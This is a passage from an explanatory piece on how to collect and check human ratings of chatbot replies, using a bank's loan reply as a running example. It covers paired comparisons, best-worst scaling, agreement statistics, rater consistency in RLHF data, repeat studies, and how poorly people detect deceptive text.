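The bank can also check the model's predictions. Suppose a third reply, Z, gives the rate in a long final sentence, and raters choose B over Z as the more deceptive in 75 of 100 comparisons. The difference between A and Z should then be 2.20, so raters should choose A over Z about 90 times in 100. If they choose A only 60 times, a single scale does not describe these replies well, perhaps because raters look at different things in different pairs.

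For a large collection, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Raters don't need to see every pair, which would mean 1,999,000 comparisons for 2,000 replies. But the comparisons have to connect all the texts, as Shah, Parekh and colleagues note in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). If raters compared loan replies only with each other and mortgage replies only with each other, the bank could not place the two groups on one scale.

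The model gives the same result whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. If 75 people would always choose A and the other 25 would always choose B, the difference is still 1.10, as it would be if every rater had a 75% chance of choosing A. A bank that wants to know whether some customers read the reply differently has to look at each rater's choices.

### What comparisons leave out

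Bradley-Terry scores give an order and distances but no zero point. Scores of 1.10 for A and 0 for B lead to the same predictions as 6.10 and 5. The bank would learn that B is less deceptive than A, but not whether B, which still leaves out the 30 per cent, is acceptable. To find out, the bank could include a reply that states the full cost, or ask raters a yes/no question about some of the replies.

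The distances can also mislead, because they reflect how reliably raters pick the winner and not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the examples of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Raters would almost always choose the improved text in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

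Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five raters how much they would pay to get the chatbot answer they preferred instead of the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters estimated that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing an answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Training on amounts should make a model better at predicting them, but the size of the gap suggests that the raters were not naming amounts at random. However, the payments were hypothetical, and five people cannot represent a bank's customers.

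### Experiments on the same items

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) directly compared the two methods. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the scores, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For the comparisons, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two picks show the order of five of the six pairs in a set, all except the middle two terms.

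Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set, so each term received 80 judgments. A term's score was the share of those judgments in which workers picked it as most positive, minus the share in which they picked it as most negative. A term picked as most positive 40 times and most negative 8 times would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Both versions used about 64,000 answers. The researchers repeatedly split the answers in half at random, ranked the terms using each half, and scored how closely the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning an identical order.

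| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1,621 single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 444 phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The gap was small overall, but the scale was close to useless for positive phrases with a negation. Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with 30 per cent as many answers. When the same workers rated 180 of the terms again, minutes to days later, they gave a different score in 37 per cent of cases.

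The comparison is based on the number of answers, though, and a best-worst question takes more work than a single score. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. If that holds for each question, 30 per cent as many questions would still take 1.35 times as long. With chatbot replies, raters would have to read four paragraphs instead of four words. The method also doesn't guarantee agreement on longer texts. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), people's agreement beyond chance was 0.51 to 0.56 for the best text in a set and 0.62 to 0.65 for the worst, where 1 would be perfect.

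Shah and colleagues tested paired comparisons against scores in seven tasks, with 100 people each. Comparisons produced fewer errors or disagreements in all seven, but the advantage varied widely. For distances between cities, 17 per cent of the comparisons were wrong, against 46 per cent of the orderings derived from people's numerical estimates. For the originality, clarity and relevance of advertising taglines, the task closest to rating a text, disagreement was 29 per cent with comparisons and 31 per cent with scores. Comparing was also faster. The tagline task took 251 seconds with comparisons and 342 with scores, although people who compared probably gave fewer answers because each question covered two items. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found that comparisons of captions were faster and more consistent than scores.

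The number of points on a rating scale seems to make little difference. Han and colleagues collected ten ratings of the sentiment of each of 100 product reviews in several formats. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, single ratings scored 0.74 with a seven-point scale, 0.74 with a slider and 0.64 with a blank line. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students rate 150 items, including chatbot answers, on three scales. The group's reliability was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the study tested the range of numbers, not the fineness of the steps.

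Recent results on chatbot answers show that comparisons are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of them. They did so in 73.9 per cent of the comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent of those where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance. Comparing texts also does not make a vague property easier to agree on. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four people compared 60 pairs of texts for how much fear of immigration they expressed, and agreed only modestly. These pairs were probably harder than average, because the researchers had picked ones on which human-based and machine-made scores conflicted.

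### Choosing a format

If the bank wants to know whether replies meet a rule, it should ask raters a yes/no question. If it wants to know how acceptable customers find its replies, or whether clarity has improved since last year, it needs a scale with labelled points, because comparisons only measure replies relative to each other. Seven points are enough, and a slider is only slightly more reliable. The bank should also have some old replies rescored, as it would after changing its guidelines, to check whether its raters have become stricter.

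Paired comparisons suit a choice between two versions of a chatbot, where only the difference matters. Many versions require many more comparisons. *HEART* (2026) compared 16 language models with one another and with people on emotional support, which took 42,000 comparisons for 300 conversations. Best-worst scaling is most useful for ranking short texts that differ subtly, such as headlines or product names.

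For long replies, reading time is a better measure of the budget than the number of answers. Suppose the bank can pay for 10,000 readings of its 2,000 replies, or five per reply. It can buy any one of these:

| Format | Questions | What the bank gets |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10,000 | Five scores per reply |
| Paired comparison | 5,000 | The order within 5,000 pairs |
| Best-worst scaling, sets of four | 2,500 | The order within 12,500 pairs, some of them repeated |

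Best-worst scaling yields the most comparisons per reading, but 2,500 sets are too few for 2,000 replies under Kiritchenko and Mohammad's rule of thumb, which would require 3,000 to 4,000. The bank could rank fewer replies, or pilot two formats and keep the more reliable one.

When raters judge deceptiveness, seeing two replies side by side can also change what they know. A rater who reads "our standard rate applies" in reply B learns that reply A left something out, but a customer who sees only reply A would not know this. The comparison helps if the bank wants raters to find omissions. If the bank wants to know how customers would react to reply A, raters should see that reply alone.

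## How reliable are the ratings?

To find out how much its ratings would change if it collected them again, a team has to compare ratings that should match. Most teams compare different people's ratings of the same text, because they already have those. A team can also ask the same person to rate the text again later, or repeat the whole study with new people.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same rating. For example, if two raters each judge whether 100 replies are deceptive and give the same answer for 80 of them, their percent agreement is 80%.

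| | B: deceptive | B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A: not deceptive | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, but mainly because both say "not deceptive" about almost everything. Of the 14 replies that at least one of them called deceptive, they agreed on only four. If A had called a random 10 per cent of the replies deceptive and B a random 8 per cent, without reading any, they would still have agreed on about 84:

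0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836

Cohen's kappa is the agreement above this level, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved above it:

κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If raters A and B had each called half of the replies deceptive, 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review for which trained readers classified research papers, the readers agreed on one question in 95.8 per cent of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.718. On another question they agreed in 89.83 per cent of cases, and kappa was 0.867. Kappa was higher on the second question because chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 23 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent on the first. The 89.83 per cent may be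 slightly too high, because the researchers assumed that two readers had agreed whenever the log contained no disagreement between them.

Kappa is unstable when one answer is rare. If A and B had agreed on six deceptive replies instead of four, and each had still labeled the same total number as deceptive, kappa would have risen from 0.39 to 0.63. A bank that measures deceptiveness on a random sample of its replies would therefore need a large sample to get a stable kappa.

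Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each text, researchers calculate the share of pairs of raters who agree. If four people call the loan reply "not deceptive" and one calls it "deceptive", six of the ten pairs agree, so the share is 0.6. The researchers then average these shares over all texts and correct for chance as before. Each text needs the same number of ratings, but the raters can differ from text to text.

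Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing, and it can count a near miss as better than a wide one. It compares the disagreement within texts with the disagreement one would expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the texts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose raters A and B score four replies, giving 2 and 3 to the first, 6 and 6 to the second, 1 and 2 to the third, and 5 and 7 to the fourth. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 4, or 1.5 on average. Across all 28 possible pairs of the eight scores, the average squared difference is 10.3. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/10.3, or 0.85. Treating the scores as unordered categories would count only the two 6s as agreement and lower alpha to 0.19. Alpha is therefore hard to interpret when a report omits how disagreement was counted.

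Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to aim for at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. But these coefficients depend on the texts as well as the raters. The five clarity scores for the loan reply were all within a point of 6. If all the bank's replies were equally clear, alpha would be close to zero even if the raters never differed by much, because the replies would not differ in clarity.

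Many recent figures are far below Krippendorff's limits. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study on astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team gave the same label in 41 to 44 per cent of cases (kappa 0.17). The researchers concluded that they could not use these labels to validate any human or machine judge, and recommended fewer categories with criteria that people can check.

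### One rater or the average of several

Low agreement between individuals doesn't necessarily make their average unreliable. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people compared research proposals written by four language models. Agreement on which proposal was better was low (alpha = 0.238), but the models' ranking stayed the same whichever rater the researchers left out. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend on any one person, though it is a weaker test than collecting new ratings because most of the data stay the same each time.

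The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability grows with the number of raters. It starts from *r*, the reliability of one rater, which one can estimate from the correlation between two raters' scores. Suppose that each score is the sum of the reply's own value and a random error. If *r* is 0.3, 30 per cent of the variance in the scores comes from the replies and 70 per cent from error. Averaging over *k* raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by *k*, so the reliability of the average is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/k). The general formula is:

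reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

The first few raters improve reliability most, and going from 0.81 to 0.90 takes 11 more raters. The formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from a group's. The 12 graduate students who tested grading scales for Li and colleagues reached a group reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale. If this is the reliability of the average of all 12 students' ratings, a single student's reliability was about 0.65. Comparing the 0.957 with another study's figure for single raters would give a false picture of which raters were more reliable.

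The formula assumes that disagreement is random error, independent between raters. That assumption fails for the loan reply, where most raters missed the same omission. With 500 raters instead of five, the bank would get a very stable mean close to 2.8, and the formula would treat every 6 like C's as an error. When people disagree because they hold different values, the average can also be very reliable yet match nobody's opinion.

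### More texts or more raters?

A bank that wants a reliable score for each reply needs many raters per reply. If it only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, it can use fewer raters per reply, because errors also average out across replies. With 10,000 ratings, it could have 500 replies with 20 ratings each, 2,000 with five, or 10,000 with one.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice by simulation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, point out that the common practice of collecting three to five labels per text comes from research on training models, not on evaluating them. They fitted their simulator to five sets of human answers:

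- whether social media comments are toxic (107,620 comments)
- whether chatbot conversations are safe (350 conversations, 123 raters)
- whether texts are offensive (4,554 texts, raters from 21 countries)
- whose point of view tweets about jobs express (2,000 tweets, five raters each)
- which job changes the same tweets mention

For each simulated text, the program draws the probability of each answer, for example 70 per cent "safe" and 30 per cent "unsafe". It then draws the human ratings and model A's answers from these probabilities. Model B's answers come from a mixture of the same probabilities and random noise, so A is better by design. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per text from 1 to 500, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They looked for the smallest total at which A's advantage was statistically significant, meaning that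 two equally good models would produce a difference that large at most 5 per cent of the time.

The answer depended on the scoring method. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the raters'. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, so a model that always outputs "safe" scores worse if 30 per cent of raters answer "unsafe". The table gives results for a mixture with 30 per cent noise.

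| Human answers | Smallest total with accuracy (raters per text) | Smallest total with total variation (raters per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When the metric was accuracy, it was usually best to collect one or two ratings each for many texts. Accuracy depends only on the majority answer, so paying to measure the minority's share precisely is mostly wasteful. Total variation depends on that share, which a few raters can't estimate. If one customer in five reads the loan reply as C did, three raters will miss that view in about half of samples (0.8³ = 0.51). Ten raters will miss it in 11 per cent of samples, and 20 raters in 1 per cent.

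Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per text, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. An earlier simulation on seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), likewise found that up to 100 ratings per text could make results more reproducible for the same budget.

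But these totals cover very few texts. With 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and the last row of the table covers a single tweet. So few texts are enough in the simulator because model B has the same share of noise on every text. A real chatbot might mislead customers only about loans with introductory rates, and eight replies could easily include none about those loans. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best number for total variation was between one and eight on these datasets.

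Another simulation suggests that the usual compromise between the number of texts and the number of raters per text is a poor one. With 2,500 ratings of toxic comments and 20 per cent noise, total variation ranked A above B in 86 per cent of runs with one rater per text, 78 per cent with five, 77 per cent with 25 and 87 per cent with 250. Five raters were too few to show the spread of opinion, and paying for them left less money for rating other texts. The researchers have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings because they could not afford to collect enough.

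The simulator also treats each rating as coming from a new person. In practice, one rater may judge hundreds of texts and be strict about all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included such habits in its simulations and found that reliable results then required larger budgets. By one measure of error, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for the safety conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. The bank should therefore limit how many replies one person rates.

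### The same rater, asked again

Differences of opinion can explain why two people rate a reply differently, but not why one person gives the same reply two different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings used to train chatbots do not record a stable opinion. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.

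Their argument comes from research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is an opinion that a person forms while answering, so it depends on what the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate.

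The bank should exclude an unstable rating or give it less weight if it reflects a non-attitude, which contains no information about the rater's values. A constructed preference contains some, and better questions might produce more stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish *measurement artifacts*, which arise when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the text. They expect genuine preferences to stay similar over time and across equivalent wordings, to fit with the person's related opinions and to predict what the person does.

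Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rate by comparing the scores each person gave to similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. The same was true of 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, for which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

Both counts include reasonable differences in scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies as well as identical messages, and the same model had written both replies in only 44 of those 65. Participants who gave different scores to different replies to the same message were doing what the task required. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56 per cent of similar pairs, but this figure doesn't measure how often people changed their minds about the same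 reply either. The main analysis reports 683 similar pairs, while an appendix reports 43,933 at the same threshold and does not explain the difference.

The 44 identical cases are more convincing. One participant wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) 89 the first time and 15 the second. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four groups.

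| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

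The researchers acknowledge that the classification is their own interpretation. They could not observe what participants were thinking, and they used the type of content to decide on the category. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one ordinary greeting to another. The strong link they report between content and category is therefore partly a result of their method. There are also other possible explanations for the greeting's different scores. For example, PRISM participants often scored several replies together, so someone might give a greeting 100 when the other replies were poor and 50 when they were equally good. Because the researchers selected only cases with large differences in score, the 44 cases can't show how often people score the same reply consistently.

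PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar requests instead. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected people to rate one request as more harmful in each of the other four. About 106 of the 240 pairs of scores in the headline figure come from these four and differ by more than 15 points in the expected direction, so those raters were right by the researchers' criteria.

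The equivalent pairs are a better test of wording. About 71 per cent of the 281 paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7 per cent were more than 30 apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9 per cent of scores differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One researcher judged which pairs were equivalent and which request was worse in the unequal pairs, and readers might disagree with some of those judgements. In a small additional survey, two of 15 people gave clearly different scores to equivalent wordings.

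According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests. To assess consistency, the researchers measured how widely each person's scores varied across requests on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated items. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores to get an "inconsistency ratio". Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict.

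The researchers then drew groups of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers do not show how they got from these counts to 18.6 per cent. The comparison also removes half of the raters, not just a few unreliable ones.

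It's also unclear whether those raters were unreliable. Someone who gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 95 to a request for help with stalking varies widely within the theme, but for good reason. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the combined ratings stricter. This doesn't show that the stricter ratings are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

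The researchers also discuss several objections. One is that better statistical models could solve the problem, for example by estimating how noisy each rater is. They reply that a noise model doesn't distinguish answers with no opinion behind them from answers that depend on wording, and the two need different remedies. Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings, but this works only if they don't all lean the same way. A third is that the raters weren't paying attention. The researchers say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the type of content. Carelessness is therefore less likely to be the full explanation, though people can pass an attention check and still rate their twentieth greeting without much thought.

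Critics could also say that the problem is rare in practice, or that human ratings will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that both are open questions, though they expect people to go on judging what is safe or acceptable. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items adds about 5 per cent to the budget. The bank would need 500 ratings on top of its 10,000. They recommend showing at least 20 other texts before repeating one, and giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats. At a rate of 5 per cent, each person would have to rate 300 to 400 texts. If each of the bank's raters reads only 20 replies, the repeats can show how consistent the group is but not which individuals are inconsistent.

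Consistent raters can still misunderstand the question. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may repeat their own scores perfectly when rating the same texts again. Detecting the difference would require asking them how they understood the word.

### Repeating whole studies

Repeating an evaluation with new raters tests the whole evaluation at once, including the choice of people, the instructions and the calculations. CiTIUS's *ReproHum* describes a project in which several laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that early repeats often produced different scores and did not support the original findings.

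*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) reports eight more repeats, each covering one property from a larger study. The laboratories used a coefficient of variation to measure how far the scores differed. This is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. They regard values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. They also counted how many pairs of systems kept the same order. The table shows the results for five of the original studies.

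| What people judged | Raters | Coefficient of variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in another |
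| Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

When people picked the most and least informative of four summaries, the repeat study's results were almost identical to the original's. When people rated rewritten sentences on a slider from 0 to 100, the system that had originally come first with 90 points came last with 46 in the repeat. The results for definitions are surprising because a definition either contains an error or doesn't, and the raters could look things up online. The original raters jointly found errors in 16, 33 and 67 per cent of the three systems' definitions, and the new raters found them in 57, 51 and 54 per cent. Ratings can therefore be unreliable even when there is a right answer, if the raters struggle to find it. Each system had 300 definitions, but with only two raters, one person's strictness can affect every percentage.

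Other repeat studies have been more successful. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations of a fact-checking verdict, for each of 40 inputs, by how well they covered the important points. The scores differed slightly from those in the original study, but the main conclusions held.

An experiment can fail to repeat even when its raters were reliable. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report flaws in every experiment they selected for repetition. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's texts, excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or published incorrect numbers. Raters can't correct for such errors, and a high kappa would not reveal them.

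The bank should decide what it needs from its ratings before it judges whether they are reliable. In the readability study, the new raters ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters but scored them 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on the five-point scale. The bank would have chosen the same system as the most readable using either group's ratings. But if it had required an average score of at least 4, all three sets of texts would have passed with the original raters and only one with the new raters.

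## Can readers tell whether a text is deceptive?

Researchers test whether raters have recognised a lie by comparing their ratings of how deceptive a text seems with its veracity label, which records what the author knew or did. Agreement among raters doesn't show whether they were right.

### How researchers label lies

The most widely reused collection of labelled lies comes from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers paid 400 crowd workers a dollar each to invent a hotel review. The workers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor. They could only assume that these reviews were honest, so they left out those by first-time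 reviewers, which are more likely to be fake.

Other researchers get their labels from the writers themselves. In a dataset from the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, the players marked which of their messages were lies. Velutharambath and colleagues built DeFaBel, a collection of arguments that people wrote for claims they did or didn't believe. In the first version, people reported their beliefs after writing. But arguing for a claim can change what a person believes, which would make the label wrong. In two later versions, people therefore chose a statement they strongly believed and gave their reasons before writing one argument for it and one against it.

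Borgese and colleagues assembled the Deception Archive, which contains 41 datasets and 387,995 statements. They graded each dataset by how firmly its labels are established.

| Basis of the label | Example | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, and checkable for each statement | People describe a video that the researchers have also seen | 7 |
| Clear, but not checkable for each statement | Researchers tell people to lie or to be honest about a past experience | 22 |
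| Inferred from strong outside evidence | Courtroom testimony, labelled by the outcome of the trial | 8 |
| Inferred from weak evidence | Readers' impressions | 3 |
| Mixed | | 1 |

In over half of the datasets, researchers know what they told people to do but not whether people followed the instructions. Someone asked to describe an operation truthfully may embellish it, and someone asked to invent one may describe a real operation from another year.

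Labels inferred from impressions have a worse problem, because testing readers against them compares one set of opinions with another. A program that matches such labels has learned what people find suspicious. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies in text. Only 12 per cent used labels that someone could check for each statement, while 26 per cent used inferred labels, some of them from crowd workers or research assistants who had judged which texts were deceptive.

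### How well readers do

In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without aids or training. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports that these people were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Many of them watched or listened to a speaker, so the figures may not hold exactly for written texts.

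Ott and colleagues tested whether readers could spot fake hotel reviews from the text alone. They first tried crowd workers, some of whom seemed to answer at random, and then asked three student volunteers to judge 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They also calculated the results of pooling the three volunteers' verdicts.

| | Correct overall | Fake reviews recognised | Genuine reviews recognised |
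|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 61.9% | 36.3% | 87.5% |
| Judge 2 | 56.9% | 18.8% | 95.0% |
| Judge 3 | 53.1% | 36.3% | 70.0% |
| "Fake" if at least two judges say so | 58.1% | 23.8% | 92.5% |
| "Fake" if any judge says so | 60.6% | 61.3% | 60.0% |

Only the first judge did significantly better than chance. The three judges also barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.11), so other judges might well have judged different reviews deceptive.

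All three judges show the truth bias, as they called most of the reviews genuine. Assuming honesty is sensible in everyday life, because most of what people say is true and checking everything would take too long. But it makes a low deceptiveness rating hard to interpret, because the reader may have looked for signs of deception and found none, or may never have looked. Experience doesn't seem to help people detect deception much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which police officers and other professionals did not do significantly better than lay people.

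### When lies are rare

An accuracy of 54 per cent is nearly useless when lies are rare. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 2,000 replies, or 5 per cent, are deceptive, and that readers perform as they did in Bond and DePaulo's analysis.

| | Readers say "deceptive" | Readers say "honest" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 741 | 1,159 | 1,900 |
| Total | 788 | 1,212 | 2,000 |

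Of the 788 replies that readers call deceptive, only 47, about 6 per cent, are deceptive. The share is 5 per cent among all replies and 4.4 per cent among those that readers call honest, so readers' judgements are almost no help in identifying deceptive replies. If the bank investigated every accusation, it would look into 741 honest replies and miss more than half of the deceptive ones.

A much better judge would face the same difficulty. Someone who recognised 75 per cent of the lies and 75 per cent of the honest replies would flag 75 of the 100 lies and 475 of the 1,900 honest replies, so fewer than one accusation in seven would be correct. This calculation assumes that readers accuse as freely when lies are rare as they do in experiments, where lies are usually common. In practice they might accuse less often, which would reduce both false and correct accusations.

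### Why more readers don't solve the problem

Averaging many weak judgments works well only if readers make their mistakes independently. Suppose they do, and each has a 47 per cent chance of suspecting any deceptive reply and a 39 per cent chance of suspecting any honest one. With 1,000 readers, about 470 would suspect each deceptive reply and about 390 each honest one. The bank could then classify a reply as deceptive if more than 430 readers suspected it, and it would classify about 99 per cent of its replies correctly.

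However, 47 and 39 per cent are averages over many texts, and the share of suspicious readers varies from text to text. Only 5 readers in 100 might suspect a smooth lie, while 70 might suspect a clumsy but honest text. With more readers, the bank would measure these shares more precisely but still flag the honest text instead of the lie. More readers wouldn't help with the loan reply either, because most readers miss its omission.

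The last two rows of the hotel table show two kinds of error that the judges shared. All three leaned towards "genuine", so the majority recognised only 19 of the 80 fakes, fewer than the first or third judge did alone. Counting a review as fake if any judge suspected it corrects this leaning and finds 49 fakes, but it also mislabels 32 of the 80 genuine reviews, and overall accuracy is still only about 61 per cent. A collector can therefore correct a shared leaning by changing how many judges must suspect a review, but this doesn't add information that all the judges lack.

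### Rating detail instead

Some psychologists ask people to rate only how detailed an account is, a simpler property that is visible in the text. A fixed rule then classifies accounts with low scores as deceptive. The idea comes from research on memory. People who remember an event can usually describe more of what they saw and heard than people who make one up, and liars tend to avoid details that someone could check. Loconte and colleagues (2025) list a study by Bruno Verschuere and others (2023) among those in which methods of this kind helped people reach about 70 per cent accuracy.

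The rule needs a cut-off, though, and the right one is hard to know in advance. Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, showed each of 217 native Arabic speakers one of two videotaped interviews about a damaged laptop. Both interviewees had seen what happened, and the researchers had offered them extra money to hold information back. One did so and gave 17 details about the event, while the other told the truth and gave 41. About half of the observers only decided whether the man was lying. The others first rated the detail in his account from 1 to 10 and were told to judge that he was lying if they gave it 5 or less.

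On average, observers gave the truthful man 7.07 for detail and the liar 5.96. They noticed the difference, but the liar's average was above the cut-off, so the rule tended to classify him as truthful. An observer who sees only one interview cannot know that 17 details are few. A cut-off between the two averages would have worked better here, but the researchers could have chosen it only after seeing the scores, and it might fail for another pair of interviews.

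The paper reports that only 23 per cent of the observers who used the rule identified the liar, against 43 per cent of the others, and concludes that the rule made people considerably worse. Its counts don't support those percentages. The percentages correspond to 26 and 48 people, which add up to 74. But 74 is the total number of "lying" verdicts on both men, and only 51 of those were correct. The counts do show that observers accused someone of lying much less often when they used the rule. It is unclear how far their accuracy at spotting the liar fell, and because there was only one liar and one truthful man, the result may depend on these two people.

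Detailedness would be a poor guide to the loan reply in any case, because the theory concerns made-up memories of events and the reply misleads by leaving information out. The reply contains two precise facts, the length of the interest-free period and the time to a decision, but its author didn't have to invent either.

### Does the text contain the answer?

Readers may fail to detect deception because the wording contains no sign of it. Velutharambath and colleagues tested this on the 2,803 arguments in DeFaBel's three versions, two in German and one in English. They measured features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as shorter sentences, fewer uses of "I" and more negative emotion. None of these correlated significantly with the deception labels. Some features did in four older English datasets, but the correlations were weak and sometimes contradictory. For example, a word-counting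 program's score for "authentic" language was higher for honest opinion pieces than for deceptive ones, but the reverse was true of personal stories.

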